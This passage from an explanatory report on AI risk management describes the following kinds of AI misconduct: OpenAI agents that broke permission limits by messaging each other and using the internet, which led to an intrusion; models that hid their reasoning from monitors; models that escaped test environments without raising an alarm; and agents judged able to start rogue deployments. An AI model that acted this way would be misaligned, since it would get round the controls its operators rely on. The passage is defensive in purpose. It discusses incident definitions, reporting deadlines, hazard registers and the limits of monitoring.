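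The investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's response or its planned remedies, so readers can't learn from it why the company missed the signs in May or whether the new safeguards will work. OpenAI hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its own findings. In September, OpenAI also announced support for California bills on independent safety assessments and on standards for AI auditors.

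### Control incidents and near misses

In their October 2026 guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA define a near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming one. A control incident occurs when an agent significantly breaches its operator's policies or controls without being instructed to. The policies can be implicit, and the incident need not affect anyone outside the organisation.

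This differs from the usual meaning of a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but didn't. OpenAI's agents may have harmed nobody when they used the internet without permission in May, so many safety engineers would call that a near miss. Under the agencies' definition, it was probably already a control incident if the breach was significant. The classification could affect the response, because organisations tend to investigate incidents more urgently than near misses.

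The guidance also distinguishes control incidents from cybersecurity incidents. In a control incident the AI system is the source of the problem, while in a cybersecurity incident a system or its data is the target. The July events were both, but an agent that made unauthorised payments without hacking anything would cause only a control incident.

For the bank, a near miss might be a case where the agent tries to pay a stranger, though no attacker has told it to, and the separate program that checks payments blocks the order. No money moves, but only one safeguard prevented a loss. Near misses can also help to estimate how many failures went unnoticed. If tests show that the program blocks 95 per cent of such orders, and it blocked 19 last year, there were probably about 20 in total, so one may have got through.

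The agencies recommend that organisations agree beforehand on indicators and severity scores for both kinds of event, and practise their response. They also recommend that, after an incident, organisations inform those affected, notify the government and share information publicly. These recommendations are voluntary. NIST also plans to update its general guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents, according to its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026).

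### Reporting deadlines

State laws set binding deadlines for large developers to report incidents. Under California's SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must inform an authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give developers 72 hours to report an incident.

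Both deadlines apply to critical incidents, so most near misses fall outside them. California's definition covers deaths and injuries from a stolen or uncontrolled model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It isn't obvious that the Hugging Face incident meets any of these conditions, although Sabin reports that the Alabama attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI about it.

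OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion on 20 July and announced this the next day, well within 72 hours. A shorter deadline would have made no difference in the preceding weeks, when nobody had yet recognised what the warning signs meant. Regulators who want to learn of such signs would also have to ask for reports of near misses. They would receive many trivial reports, and developers might look less hard for events they must report.

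### When to reopen an analysis

Five kinds of event should lead the bank to reopen its analysis.

| Event | Example | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| New capability | The supplier's new model can read handwriting | Attacks that the old model could not have understood |
| New tool | The agent can now change customers' account numbers | The worst possible loss, and every threat that involves access |
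| New use | The bank lets the agent decide complaints about loans | The people affected, the possible harms and the acceptance criteria |
| Near miss | The payment program blocks an order to pay a stranger | Why earlier safeguards failed, and whether similar orders got through |
| Failed assumption | An intruder breaks into the receipt reader's supplier | Every scenario and safeguard that depends on the supplier |

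The last row is practical only if the register links each assumption to the scenarios that rely on it. The bank can then reopen four entries instead of two hundred. Each assumption also needs an owner and a defined sign that it has failed. For the assumption that agents can't communicate with one another, the sign might be a message in a shared folder, and the owner must have the authority to stop the system. An internal team at OpenAI saw such a sign in May, but no one stopped the tests in response.

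A regular review can help catch changthat nobody noticed at the time. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI reviews its framework at least once every 12 months, and also updates it when a model's capabilities change materially or new integrations raise the risk. A yearly review alone would be too slow, since the agents' first messages led to the July intrusion in about two months.

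### Monitoring as an assumption that decays

Some assumptions fail gradually, with no single event to draw attention to them. Many developers assume that a second AI model can catch an agent's misbehaviour by reading its actions and its written reasoning. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. In May, the institute had predicted such a decline. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of the properties have weakened faster than the institute expected.

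*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, describes three tests. In one, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing down any steps, which leaves a monitor no reasoning to read. It managed problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, whereas the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. In another, recent models were better than older ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, though they still struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words.

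In the third, researchers told models to escape from simulated test environments while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest environment, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45 per cent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. These figures exclude runs in which a model refused to try. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). The researchers used a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

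The tests measure what models can do when told to, and don't estimate how often they would do it in ordinary use. But they are a good reason to set an expiry date for monitoring results. If a developer's analysis allowed for 15 undetected escapes per 100 attempts, that figure would be wrong by a factor of three for Mythos 5.2 in that environment. The developer should repeat the test for every new model and decide beforehand what result would make it add another safeguard.

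This matters for OpenAI's response to the July incident, which relies heavily on reading models' reasoning. That monitoring worked well on the July transcripts, in which the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but a later model might write less about what it is doing. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

### Why no list of hazards is provably complete

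No method can show that a risk register contains every hazard, because even with HAZOP and STPA, the team has to imagine the circumstances in which a step would fail.

Some readers may take the mathematical result that NIST announced in June 2026 as proof of this. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, considers a checker, meaning any set of rules or programs that tries to verify statements about forbidden prompts, such as requests for bomb-making instructions. He proves that some true statements about these prompts are beyond any given checker. The argument has four steps:

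1. Take a forbidden prompt *x*, a large number *n*, and the statement "every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits".
2. Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can lengthen one by adding harmless words. The statement is therefore true for infinitely many of them.
3. Suppose the checker could verify the statement for some prompt. A search program could then try all prompts and all proofs until the checker accepted one, and output that prompt.
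4. The search program has a fixed part of length *c* and must also store *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits. For large *n*, *c* + log₂ *n* is less than *n*. A program shorter than *n* bits would then output *x*, which contradicts the verified statement.

The checker can therefore never verify the statement for any prompt once *n* is large enough, even though it is true for infinitely many.

NIST concludes that no finite set of guardrails is "universally robust against adversarial prompts", which is more than the proof shows. The unverifiable statement is about the length of the programs that could produce a prompt, and a filter doesn't need to know that length to block the prompt. A filter that blocked every message would be useless, but it would stop every attack. NIST's conclusion also requires assuming that a useful filter must let ordinary messages through and that people can disguise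 a harmful request in endless ways. Both assumptions are plausible, and Vassilev gives many examples of such disguises, but they are observations about language and don't follow from the theorem.

The result also gives no estimate of how many prompts would get past a particular filter, how hard they are to find or how much harm they would do, and it gives attackers no method for finding them. Because it concerns prompts, it has no direct bearing on whether a bank has overlooked wrongful refusals. NIST advises continuing to search for new attacks, updating the guardrails, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly. That advice would be sound without the theorem, because attackers keep finding new prompts.

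A second theorem is closer to the problem of completeness. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) considers a gatekeeper who must decide whether a program will ever perform a forbidden action. If it does, the gatekeeper can prove it by running the program and watching. But no procedure can certify every safe program without also certifying some unsafe ones. For example, a program could search for an even number above two that is not the sum of two primes, and perform the forbidden action only if it finds one. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture, an unsolved problem in mathematics, is true, and running it for a million steps without incident would not prove that it is safe.

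Pérez-Acle says that this is a worst case and implies no probability of harm. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, such difficulties came from deliberately awkward programs and were not typical. A gatekeeper can still approve a limited list of programs that it can check, similar to how the bank restricts the agent to a few tools. A risk register has the same asymmetry, because one unlisted failure proves that it was incomplete, but a year without one doesn't prove that it is complete.

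### Partial tests of completeness

An independent second analysis can reveal omissions, as when the two hospital teams each found many failures that the other had missed. It may also identify a danger before it causes harm. In February and March 2026, METR assessed agents that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI used internally. According to a summary in URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", but thought the agents could not have made these robust against serious efforts to shut them down. The scenario resembles what happened at OpenAI a few months later. A developer that receives such an assessment should compare it with its own register and explain every difference.

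The other test is to compare incidents with the register. Suppose the bank records 60 incidents and near misses in a year, and 51 match an existing entry. The other nine, or 15 per cent, were kinds the analysts had missed. The analysts should add these to the register and ask which step of their method ought to have found each one. If six of the nine involved a customer who had died or moved abroad, the team probably needs to consider customers' circumstances more carefully, because adding six rows would not cover the next such case.

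The bank can also estimate how many surprises are still to come. A formula by the mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good gives the chance that the next incident will be of a kind not yet seen:

P(new kind) ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / total number of incidents

If six kinds of incident occurred exactly once among the 60, the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is about 6/60, or 10 per cent. The estimate assumes that the system and its users stay much the same, and it covers only incidents that somebody notices. If the bank replaces the model behind the agent, it should start counting again, because the old incidents came from a system it no longer uses.
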